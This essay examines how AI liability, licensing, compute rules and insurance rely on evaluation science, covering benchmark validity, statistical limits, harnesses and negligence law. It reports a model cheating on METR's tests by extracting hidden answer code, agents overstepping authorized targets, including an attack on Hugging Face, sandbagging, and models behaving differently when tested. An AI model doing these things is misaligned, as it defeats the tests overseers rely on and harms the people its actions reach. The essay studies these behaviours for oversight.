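# How liability, licensing and compute rules for AI depend on the science of evaluation

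## What liability, licensing and compute rules need to know about a model

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be stopped from doing. Developers and government institutes run such tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, break into computer networks or act against its operators' wishes. The law can also address these dangers through structural measures, which act on developers or on the inputs to a model rather than on a test result alone. Courts can make developers pay for harm, regulators can require a license, legislators can limit the computing power used in training, and governments can require developers to carry insurance.

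People often propose structural measures, such as liability, licensing and compute rules, as alternatives to testing, partly because the tests are still immature. According to the complementarity argument, these measures cannot replace evaluation, because courts, regulators, legislators and insurers all need credible measurements of risk to do their work. Whether the argument holds depends on what each of them has to find out about a model, and when.

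### What there is to measure

A capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. A propensity evaluation measures how readily the model does harmful things of its own accord, for example when testers give it a chance to cause harm while it seems to be unobserved. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) credits this distinction to a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, and adds that success at a task is little evidence of when a system will attempt it. A safeguard evaluation measures how well the protections around a model hold up when testers try to get past them.

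Liability, licensing and compute rules all depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. A test that finds no dangerous ability is weak evidence that none exists, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Evaluation science is the methods that show whether an evaluation measures what it is meant to and how large its error is.

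For misuse, the relevant measure is usually uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to achieve something, or how much faster they achieve it, with a model than with the best alternative, such as a search engine and published manuals. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes the ratio *U* = *HAI* / *H*, where *HAI* is the performance of people working with the model and *H* is the performance of people working with ordinary tools only. If 30 percent of people finish a task with the model and 10 percent finish it without, *U* is 3. The paper also proposes testing the model alone to see whether the people contributed anything. When nobody succeeds without the model, *H* is zero and the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign of a new capability.

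The ratio is easy to read, but it leaves out the base rate, which would matter a great deal to an insurer. A rise from 1 success in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 and a rise from 10 percent to 50 percent both give *U* = 5.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anyone with the right records can calculate it without testing the model. According to a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sixteen H100s, a type of AI chip, would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the same speed, they would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

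### What each regime has to decide

Negligence law requires people and companies to take reasonable care not to injure others. A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and caused a loss as a result. Whether the defendant fell short depends on the foreseeable risk, how serious the harm was and how burdensome it would have been to prevent, as Kevin Frazier explains in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Courts also look to statutes, industry custom and expert opinion.

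One hypothetical case shows where measurement enters. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a company that releases a model without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse or fitting it with reasonably effective safeguards. Someone uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. He could not have done so without the model, or if the safeguards had been reasonable. That last sentence carries most of the case, and it is an empirical claim. Whether he could have managed without the model is a question of uplift. Whether better safeguards would have stopped him is what a safeguard evaluation is for. (Strict liability, under which a developer pays however careful it was, removes the inquiry into care.)

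A license here is permission that a company must obtain before training or releasing a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes controls on release that would work in stages. Companies would first share their own test results, independent bodies would later run tests, and regulators could eventually authorize deployment based on those tests. If the results did not show that the model and its safeguards were acceptably safe, regulators could order more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

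Congress has enacted nothing of this kind, though Jonathan Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, counts several bipartisan bills that would require audits or pre-deployment evaluations. California's statute, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but does not require them to seek permission.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or limits apply. The case for it begins with scaling laws, the empirical pattern that more training compute tends to go with more capability, which can in turn go with more risk (*International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that regulators can measure compute early and outsiders can verify it. They want it used only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve an evaluation.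 Its role is limited because, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), capability is already an imperfect proxy for risk, and compute is an even less direct one.

The draft treaty relies on compute much more heavily. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require inspectors' approval for runs above 10²². A badly set limit therefore matters more here than in a filter, where setting it too low means some developers undergo an unnecessary assessment. A ban could forbid harmless models if its limit is too low, or permit the models it was meant to stop if the limit is too high. The draft uses testing to guard against a limit that is too high. Its technical body could monitor runs between the two limits and pause any that showed worrying capabilities, and the treaty provides for evaluations of the resulting models.

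An insurance premium is the price of cover for a period, usually a year. The insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the probability of a claim multiplied by its average size, and adds expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty. A 1 percent yearly chance of a $50 million claim gives an expected loss of $500,000 a year. For ordinary car accidents, an insurer can estimate both probability and size from past claims. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) includes assessable probability and severity among its six criteria for an insurable risk. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers will have enough incidents to model many AI harms, especially catastrophic ones.

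### The complementarity argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Liability, licensing, compute limits and insurance each require someone to judge how much risk a model, or a developer's conduct, creates.
2. For the gravest harms there is little or no accident record, so evaluation is the main source for that judgment.
3. Where evaluation is weak, the person responsible judges arbitrarily or never judges at all.
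4. Structural measures therefore depend on evaluation and cannot replace it.

In a post about the difficulty of testing its own systems, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concluded that effective AI governance depends on the ability to evaluate AI systems meaningfully. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) describes AI governance as fundamentally an evidence problem, but the standard it sets is enough evidence to be confident in a decision, which can be a lower bar than measuring the system precisely. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a similar argument, but only about insurance. It compares AI underwriters to a fire insurer that doesn't know whether wood burns more easily than brick, and so would not want to sell fire insurance.

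Even Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who wants liability at the center of AI governance, accepts in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that any program for reducing AI risk depends, at least implicitly, on an estimate of how large the risk is.

Weil is also the clearest advocate of the opposing view, that structural measures are valuable because they work when nobody can measure the risk. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argues that an approval system needs regulators who can tell acceptable from unacceptable risks beforehand, while experts still disagree wildly about them. Liability doesn't require that agreement, because courts assign responsibility after someone is hurt. Until then, the developer, who knows the system best, decides how much to spend on preventing harm.

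The draft treaty describes limits on capabilities as preferable, but it limits compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before someone trains it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that a high evidentiary bar leads governments to neglect certain risks systematically. It cites tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for evidence helped delay regulation, and recommends that the first AI rules aim at producing evidence.

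The premise that every regime needs a judgment of risk still holds, but only in a weak form. Even the treaty's cap rests on an estimate, since the drafters chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they do not expect models built with current algorithms to be dangerous below that level. But that is one rough estimate for a whole class of models, with some margin for error, and the drafters can revise it, whereas a licensing regulator needs a new estimate for every application.

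Whether evaluation is the main source of information about a model depends on when the decision is made. A jury decides after a failure, and Weil seems right that how a system fails is itself new information about it. A regulator deciding on a release has no failure to examine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends modeling, simulation and adversarial testing when policymakers must act before anyone has observed the harm, and much of that is evaluation. So the argument is much stronger for licensing than for liability.

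Some also hope that structural measures will produce the missing measurements. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) suggest that insurance gives private firms a reason to measure and predict risk more accurately. The history of cyber insurance is discouraging. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to help that market grow because it believed insurers would collect the data and identify the best defenses. Ten years later the government stopped waiting for them to do so and passed a law requiring companies to report incidents.

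### Three claims of different strength

"Licensing needs evaluation" can mean that without evaluation a licensing regime cannot operate at all, that it cannot operate accurately, or that its decisions cannot survive legal challenge. People who argue that evaluation and regulation complement each other tend not to distinguish these claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

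A regime can usually still operate when the evidence about a model is inconclusive. A court always reaches a result, because the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence does not settle the question. A licensing statute can do the same by requiring the applicant to prove safety. Developers already make decisions on inconclusive tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

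Insurance is the closest to breaking down, because an insurer that cannot price a risk can decline to cover it. CSIS cites a news report that state commissioners approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. A few specialist insurers do sell AI coverage, with maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. Weil favors making insurance compulsory, with a requirement that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities. Under that rule, a developer that could find neither an affordable policy nor the capital to insure itself could not deploy the model.

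The complaint that premiums are inaccurate is much better supported. Schwarcz and Wolff's *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) reports that most cyber insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry sector because they have no good way to assess its security. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same for AI. Such premiums may keep an insurer solvent, but a developer that spends heavily on safety pays about as much as one that doesn't. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) partly defends crude premiums, arguing that they still reduce risky activity by making it more expensive, although the firms that carry on may be no more careful.

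Weil's proposal for punitive damages depends on the jury's estimate of how likely a catastrophe was. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial injures 100 participants, and the jury finds that deploying it also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each plaintiff receives $20 million on top of compensation. Had the jury settled on 0.02 percent, each would receive $2 million. The court could follow the procedure correctly with either figure, and without a decent way of estimating such probabilities, it is hard to see how anyone would notice a mistake. Weil calls estimating them a formidable challenge and has urged safety researchers to work on it.

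American courts can set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary, and they can exclude expert testimony that rests on unreliable methods. A correct decision may therefore still be overturned if officials cannot show how they reached it. A commentary in Lawfare notes that the AI Risk Management Framework, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". A company denied a license would presumably begin its challenge with that passage.

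Courts seldom demand a statistical basis for a number in a statute, so even a crude FLOP limit set by legislators can be legally safe. Regulators are far more vulnerable to legal challenge, and their refusal to license a particular model can be overturned on appeal even if they are right about the danger.

| Regime | Who decides, and when | Quantity needed | What decision-makers use today |
|---|---|---|---|
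| Negligence liability | Judge and jury, after a harm | Probability and severity of the foreseeable harm, against the burden of precautions; uplift from the model | Statutes, industry custom, expert testimony |
| License to train or release | Regulator, before training or release | Risk remaining once safeguards are in place, against an acceptable level | No US federal licensing statute; developers decide on their own tests |
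| Compute threshold | Legislature or treaty body, before training | Training compute at which dangerous capabilities become likely | Estimated training FLOP, mainly as a filter for further scrutiny |
| Insurance premium | Insurer, before each policy period | Probability and size of claims | In cyber insurance, the nearest model: revenue, sector and questionnaires. For AI: exclusions and low limits |

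## Judging whether an evaluation result can carry legal weight

A judge, licensing officer or underwriter who receives a test score can seldom rerun the test, but can question whoever ran it. Five questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Does the test measure the risk in dispute?
2. Would a repeat of the test give about the same figure?
3. Did the testers try hard enough that a low score means the model can't do the task?
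4. Could the model have behaved differently because it was under test?
5. Did anyone independent of the developer have enough access to check?

The order of the questions matters a little, because whether a score is repeatable is irrelevant if the test measures the wrong thing. How many of the questions need a good answer depends on what the result is meant to prove. A model that breaks into a test network by a route it found itself can break into similar networks, however little effort the testers made. But a developer who offers a low score as proof of safety needs a good answer to all five questions.

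### Does the test measure the risk?

Construct validity is how well a score supports the claim people base on it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it always measures something countable in place of what people care about. GSM8K, for example, measures exact answers to grade-school word problems in place of "multi-step mathematical reasoning".

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 percent of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended, and fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Almost half of the papers that defined what they were measuring used a contested definition. One of the contested terms is "harmlessness", the kind of word that appears in statutes. The review covers published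 academic benchmarks up to 2024, so it is weaker evidence about the private tests that developers and government institutes run for weapons-related abilities.

Careful vetting of a benchmark doesn't settle whether its results can carry legal weight either, as the history of SWE-bench Verified shows. The benchmark has 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. The model gets a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the code from before the fix, and has to write the change. It passes if the change passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removing the bad ones.

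Less than two years later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a second review of the benchmark. The company picked 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Many of the hidden tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. In one case the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

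The 59.4 percent is an error rate only for the problems OpenAI audited, which were the hardest for its model. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. If those 82 were impossible to solve, a model that solved all the others would score about 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, so the last few points of progress on the benchmark could have little to do with programming ability.

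OpenAI also found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, so they had been trained on those problems. Because bad tests lower a score and memorized answers raise it, a court can't use the score even as an upper or lower limit on a model's ability.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 27.4 percent broken, and a separate panel of engineers found 34.1 percent. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because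 some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A regulator who wrote SWE-Bench Pro into a rule on the strength of OpenAI's February recommendation would have needed to amend the rule within the year.

These are coding tests, where checking an answer should be easy. The gap is likely to be wider for harms that depend on how people use a model. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Those scores would do little to help a plaintiff injured by the warm version, and the developer could cite them in its defense. In biology, researchers have run a randomized trial with novices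 in a laboratory, which comes much closer to measuring uplift than exam-style questions do.

### Would a repeat give the same figure?

Only 16 percent of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, a reader cannot tell whether a three-point gap between two models is real.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, publishes the uncertainty in its estimates. It expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR estimated 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is almost five times the bottom, but the estimate was still precise enough for METR's purpose. METR wanted to know whether the model was a modest step beyond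 earlier ones, and every value in the interval was compatible with that.

The same method broke down on a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests consist of more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR (2026) caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate then depended on what METR did with the attempts in which the model cheated:

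| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest. That gap comes from a scoring decision, so running the tests again would not close it. In litigation, each side's expert could pick the row that helped their client and credibly defend it.

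The first row has the advantage that METR settled on its rule before seeing the results, which makes the rule harder to bend. But the rule counts a model that cheated on a task as unable to do it, and nobody knows whether that is true. METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend. A poor measurement can be enough when a model is well short of the threshold that matters, but it is no use when the model is close to it.

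Scores on safety tests also depend on the test format. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety differs by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, such as multiple choice and open-ended answers. If a license required a score of 90 percent, the same model might pass in one format and fail in another.

### What a run of clean tests proves

Developers often want to show that a model never does something. If testers run 1,000 independent trials and see no failures, the true failure rate may still be above zero, because a model that fails rarely could pass all 1,000 by chance.

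To see how large the true rate could be, call it *p*. The chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, the highest rate still compatible with a clean run is the one that would produce such a run only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 1,000 clean trials, the upper limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3 percent.

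Whether an upper limit of 0.3 percent is reassuring depends on how often people use the model. A service that handles 10 million requests a day could fail about 30,000 times and still be consistent with the test. The real number may be far smaller, or zero, but 1,000 trials can't show that. To lower the limit to one failure in a million uses, testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure. One failure in the original 1,000 would raise the limit from 0.3 to about 0.47 percent.

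Even these limits favor the developer, because they assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one dangerous request are closer to a single trial than to a thousand. The second assumption fits misuse poorly, because an attacker searches for the rare wording that works and then uses it repeatedly, rather than sending requests at random. A failure rate of 0.3 percent in testing could become close to 100 percent for that attacker.

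OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, contains a claim of this kind. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time. OpenAI reports a rate of 0 percent for Astra. If the test had 100 independent cases, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. With 1,000 cases, that upper limit would fall to 0.3 percent.

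The comparison between the two models is much more reliable than the zero result. A model that oversteps 48 percent of the time would have about a two-in-a-million chance of never overstepping in just 20 independent cases, so a small test could show that Astra behaves better on it. This would help a developer argue that it had fixed a known problem. But an insurer needs the absolute rate, and a small test would be nearly useless for estimating it.

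### Did the testers try hard enough?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. ARC Prize, the organization behind it, tested Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it sees and remembers. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The second uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows long.

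ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's features. ARC Prize published both scores on the same day. The lower score cost about $26,000 to produce and the higher one about $19,000. With reasoning effort set to "low", Astra scored 17.5 percent with the standard harness and 98.0 percent with OpenAI's features. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7 percent with OpenAI's features, well above its best score with the standard harness.

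A regulator who saw only the 17.5 percent score would conclude that the model was bad at these games. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test anything dangerous, and its makers acknowledge that its closed-ended games don't represent the complexity of the real world. But the effect of the harness isn't specific to games, so a low score on a hacking or biology test might also reflect the harness more than the model.

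OpenAI had run into the problem two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff were puzzled by how badly GPT-5.6 Sol did at the games. They found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. When they turned on the two settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI had a good reason to investigate, because a low score on a famous benchmark is bad for business. It has no such reason to investigate a low score on a test of whether a model can help build weapons, because a low score there is good news. A regulator should probably assume that developers try less hard to bring out a model's full ability on those tests, unless they can document otherwise.

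The right harness depends on what the decision-maker wants to know, but a comparison of two models requires the same harness for both. The most widely circulated comparison at Astra's launch put its 99.9 percent against Sol's 7.8 percent, though only Sol had used the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had printed that comparison. With the same harness, the figures were 62.7 and 7.8 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

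To find out what a model could do if misused, testers need at least the tools that customers and attackers will have. A developer who files a percentage score should therefore also describe the harness and the amount spent, and show whether the score was still rising when testing stopped. If it was, the testers had not found the limit of the model's ability.

### Could the model have known?

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that models can perform worse in evaluations than in other contexts, a pattern called sandbagging. Researchers have observed it in experiments, but how often it happens outside them is much less clear.

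When a model can recognize that it is being tested, reassuring results are mostly what lose legal weight. A model that demonstrates a dangerous ability has that ability whether or not it recognized the test, but one that behaves well might have done so only because it knew it was being tested. METR anticipated this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned a good deal about its test environment. METR took some comfort from the model's fairly open cheating, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But METR said it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehavior, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

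By that reasoning, Astra's 0 percent is reassuring only if someone can rule out that the model behaved well because it was being tested. METR thinks the usual pre-release tests can't rule that out, because doing so requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

### Who had access?

METR got more access to GPT-5.6 Sol than an ordinary customer would. OpenAI provided a version without the usual safeguards, let METR read the model's raw reasoning and answered a questionnaire about risk. In return, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not lead it to change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation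 as formal oversight.

A more ambitious arrangement at Anthropic had the same problem. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR worked there with access to staff, results from unreleased models, and internal data on training and computing power. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index of benchmarks, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3 times.

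Access to internal data clearly improved METR's answer. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and METR, which had seen the internal data, dismissed the polls as very weak evidence. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment more than METR would like.

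Courts and regulators can sometimes obtain information that companies withhold from the public. A court can order a company to disclose documents under seal, and a statute can entitle a regulator to the unredacted report. An insurer can only threaten to refuse coverage if the company won't share the information.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should routinely have secure access to non-public information and should state how far their conclusions rest on the company's word. They note that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it, and they recommend that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. A court examining an accident should therefore ask which version the evaluators tested and whether the injured person was using it.

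Independence and quality are separate matters, though. The engineers who exposed the flaws in SWE-bench Verified worked for OpenAI, which had created the benchmark and had been reporting its own models' scores on it.

### What evaluators measure well

Evaluations are most reliable when a computer can check the answer, mainly in software and mathematics. Progress in those fields is not in serious doubt. In November 2026 METR released an updated set of tests, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add in the rest of the title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

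Models did much worse on tasks where recognizing success takes judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These findings are useful, but they depend on human graders, who are slower and more expensive than an automatic check and may disagree with each other.

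In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argues that benchmarks give a biased picture of AI capabilities because they favor clear-cut, checkable tasks, while real work is messier. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of real tasks its models completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. His evidence comes mainly from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has not released comparable data. If he is right, a regulator who relies on benchmarks will tend to overestimate what models can do in practice. Weak elicitation causes the opposite error, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

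Comparisons between two models are also fairly dependable when both are run on the same test and harness, since many of the test's faults affect both. Evaluators are getting better at finding those faults. OpenAI credits AI agents with making it practical to inspect prompts, hidden tests and failed attempts on a scale that was once too expensive.

An expert witness today could say with some confidence that a model can perform a particular task, or that it performs the task better than its predecessor. Legal decisions, though, will often depend on how frequently a model will cause harm once people are using it. Established safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behavior.

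## Showing what reasonable care required

A plaintiff who sues an AI developer for negligence has to prove breach, meaning that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have taken. She doesn't have to prove how often the developer's model causes harm. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan finds in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Some states may treat AI models as products, which would make further rules apply, but no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product.

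### Duty and foreseeability

A plaintiff must establish a duty of care before showing that it was breached. Defendants seldom contest the general duty when someone has suffered bodily injury or property damage. The duty extends to people who never used the product. CBS News' *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him* reports that a North Carolina man sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to poison him. He alleges negligent design and a negligent failure to warn. OpenAI responded that it had banned her and given information to the police.

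The duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer probably has no negligence claim under current law. Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill this gap by recognizing a duty to take care not to release AI agents whose behavior would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. In his closest precedent, New York's highest court let a victim sue an investment bank over its employee's fraud. The court stressed that the bank knew, or should have known, that this employee was a particular risk. Researchers have seen models deceive people in test environments, so Ramakrishnan considers fraud by an AI agent readily foreseeable. Test results could therefore help establish that a duty exists.

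Foreseeability concerns the general kind of harm, and a developer's own publications can make it hard to deny that a harm was foreseeable. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. After that report, the company could hardly argue in court that such misuse was unforeseeable.

But developers can argue about how specific the foresight has to be. Victims of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University have sued OpenAI, and one suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Curley (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* that OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that in late November the company was still asking the court to dismiss the amended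 claims. An evaluation can show that a model will help some users plan violence, but not that the company should have noticed one particular user, which depends on how it monitored conversations.

Some courts may stop a case at this point, regardless of the evidence. Courts in some states have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for misuse that everyone could foresee, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to disagree in the same way about the liability of AI developers.

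### What the developer knew and what it left out

If the case survives, the plaintiff normally has to name something the developer should have done, such as running another test, adding a safeguard or delaying the release. Evaluation records help her by showing what the developer knew at the time. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites earlier cases in which a manufacturer's internal risk assessments served as evidence of the hazards it knew about or could have discovered.

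*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a mother's suit over her teenager's suicide. The court let her negligence claim proceed because she alleged that the chatbot's developers knew its risks when they released it, according to Fathom, an organization that favors independent verification of AI developers' safety practices. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury weighed the evidence.

A developer can also be careless by failing to investigate how its system performs. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) gives the example of a company that trains a medical diagnosis system mainly on data from one demographic group and never builds tests of how it performs on others. The paper classes this as negligence. It distinguishes this from recklessness, which is running a system despite clear evidence that it is unreliable, and from willful blindness, which is deliberately avoiding a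 test likely to reveal the truth.

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) describes a reasonable developer who must know the techniques in common use but need not adopt cutting-edge research that few people have put into practice. A court would probably not fault a developer for failing to use a testing method that first appeared a month before release.

The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after allegedly receiving encouragement from ChatGPT, has made OpenAI's testing central to its case. It alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day ahead of Google's Gemini. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including with state-of-the-art tests on users' mental health, and that GPT-4o passed. A jury would need to know whether those tests resembled Raine's actual conversations, because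 passing them is weak evidence of care if they didn't.

### Weighing a safeguard against the risk

The best-known test of whether a precaution was necessary comes from Judge Learned Hand, who stated it in 1947 in a case about a drifting barge. Under the Hand formula, a defendant is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden (cost) of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. A safeguard usually reduces a risk without removing it, so *P* should be the reduction in probability that the safeguard achieves.

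*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars dispute whether this formula defines negligence. Juries seldom calculate it; under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. Still, the formula lists the factors courts weigh, and it shows what happens when nobody can measure the probability.

Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and might prevent a $10 billion loss. Experts agree only that it would cut the probability of that loss by between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100.

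| Reduction in probability | Expected benefit | Result under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | Not negligent to omit it |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | Not negligent to omit it |
| 1 in 200 (0.5 percent) | $50 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 100 | $100 million | Negligent to omit it |

The formula gives no answer until the estimate narrows to one side of 0.5 percent. Averaging the range doesn't solve this, because the average depends on how the probabilities are weighted. If the plaintiff's expert treats every probability in the range as equally likely, the average is 0.505 percent and the expected benefit is $50.5 million. That exceeds the cost by half a million dollars, so the developer was negligent. If the developer's expert spreads the uncertainty evenly on a logarithmic scale, giving each tenfold step equal weight, the average is about 0.215 percent and the benefit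 is $21.5 million, so the developer was not negligent. Both methods are respectable, so the verdict depends on which one the jury believes.

Because the plaintiff has the burden of proof, bad measurement tends to help defendants.

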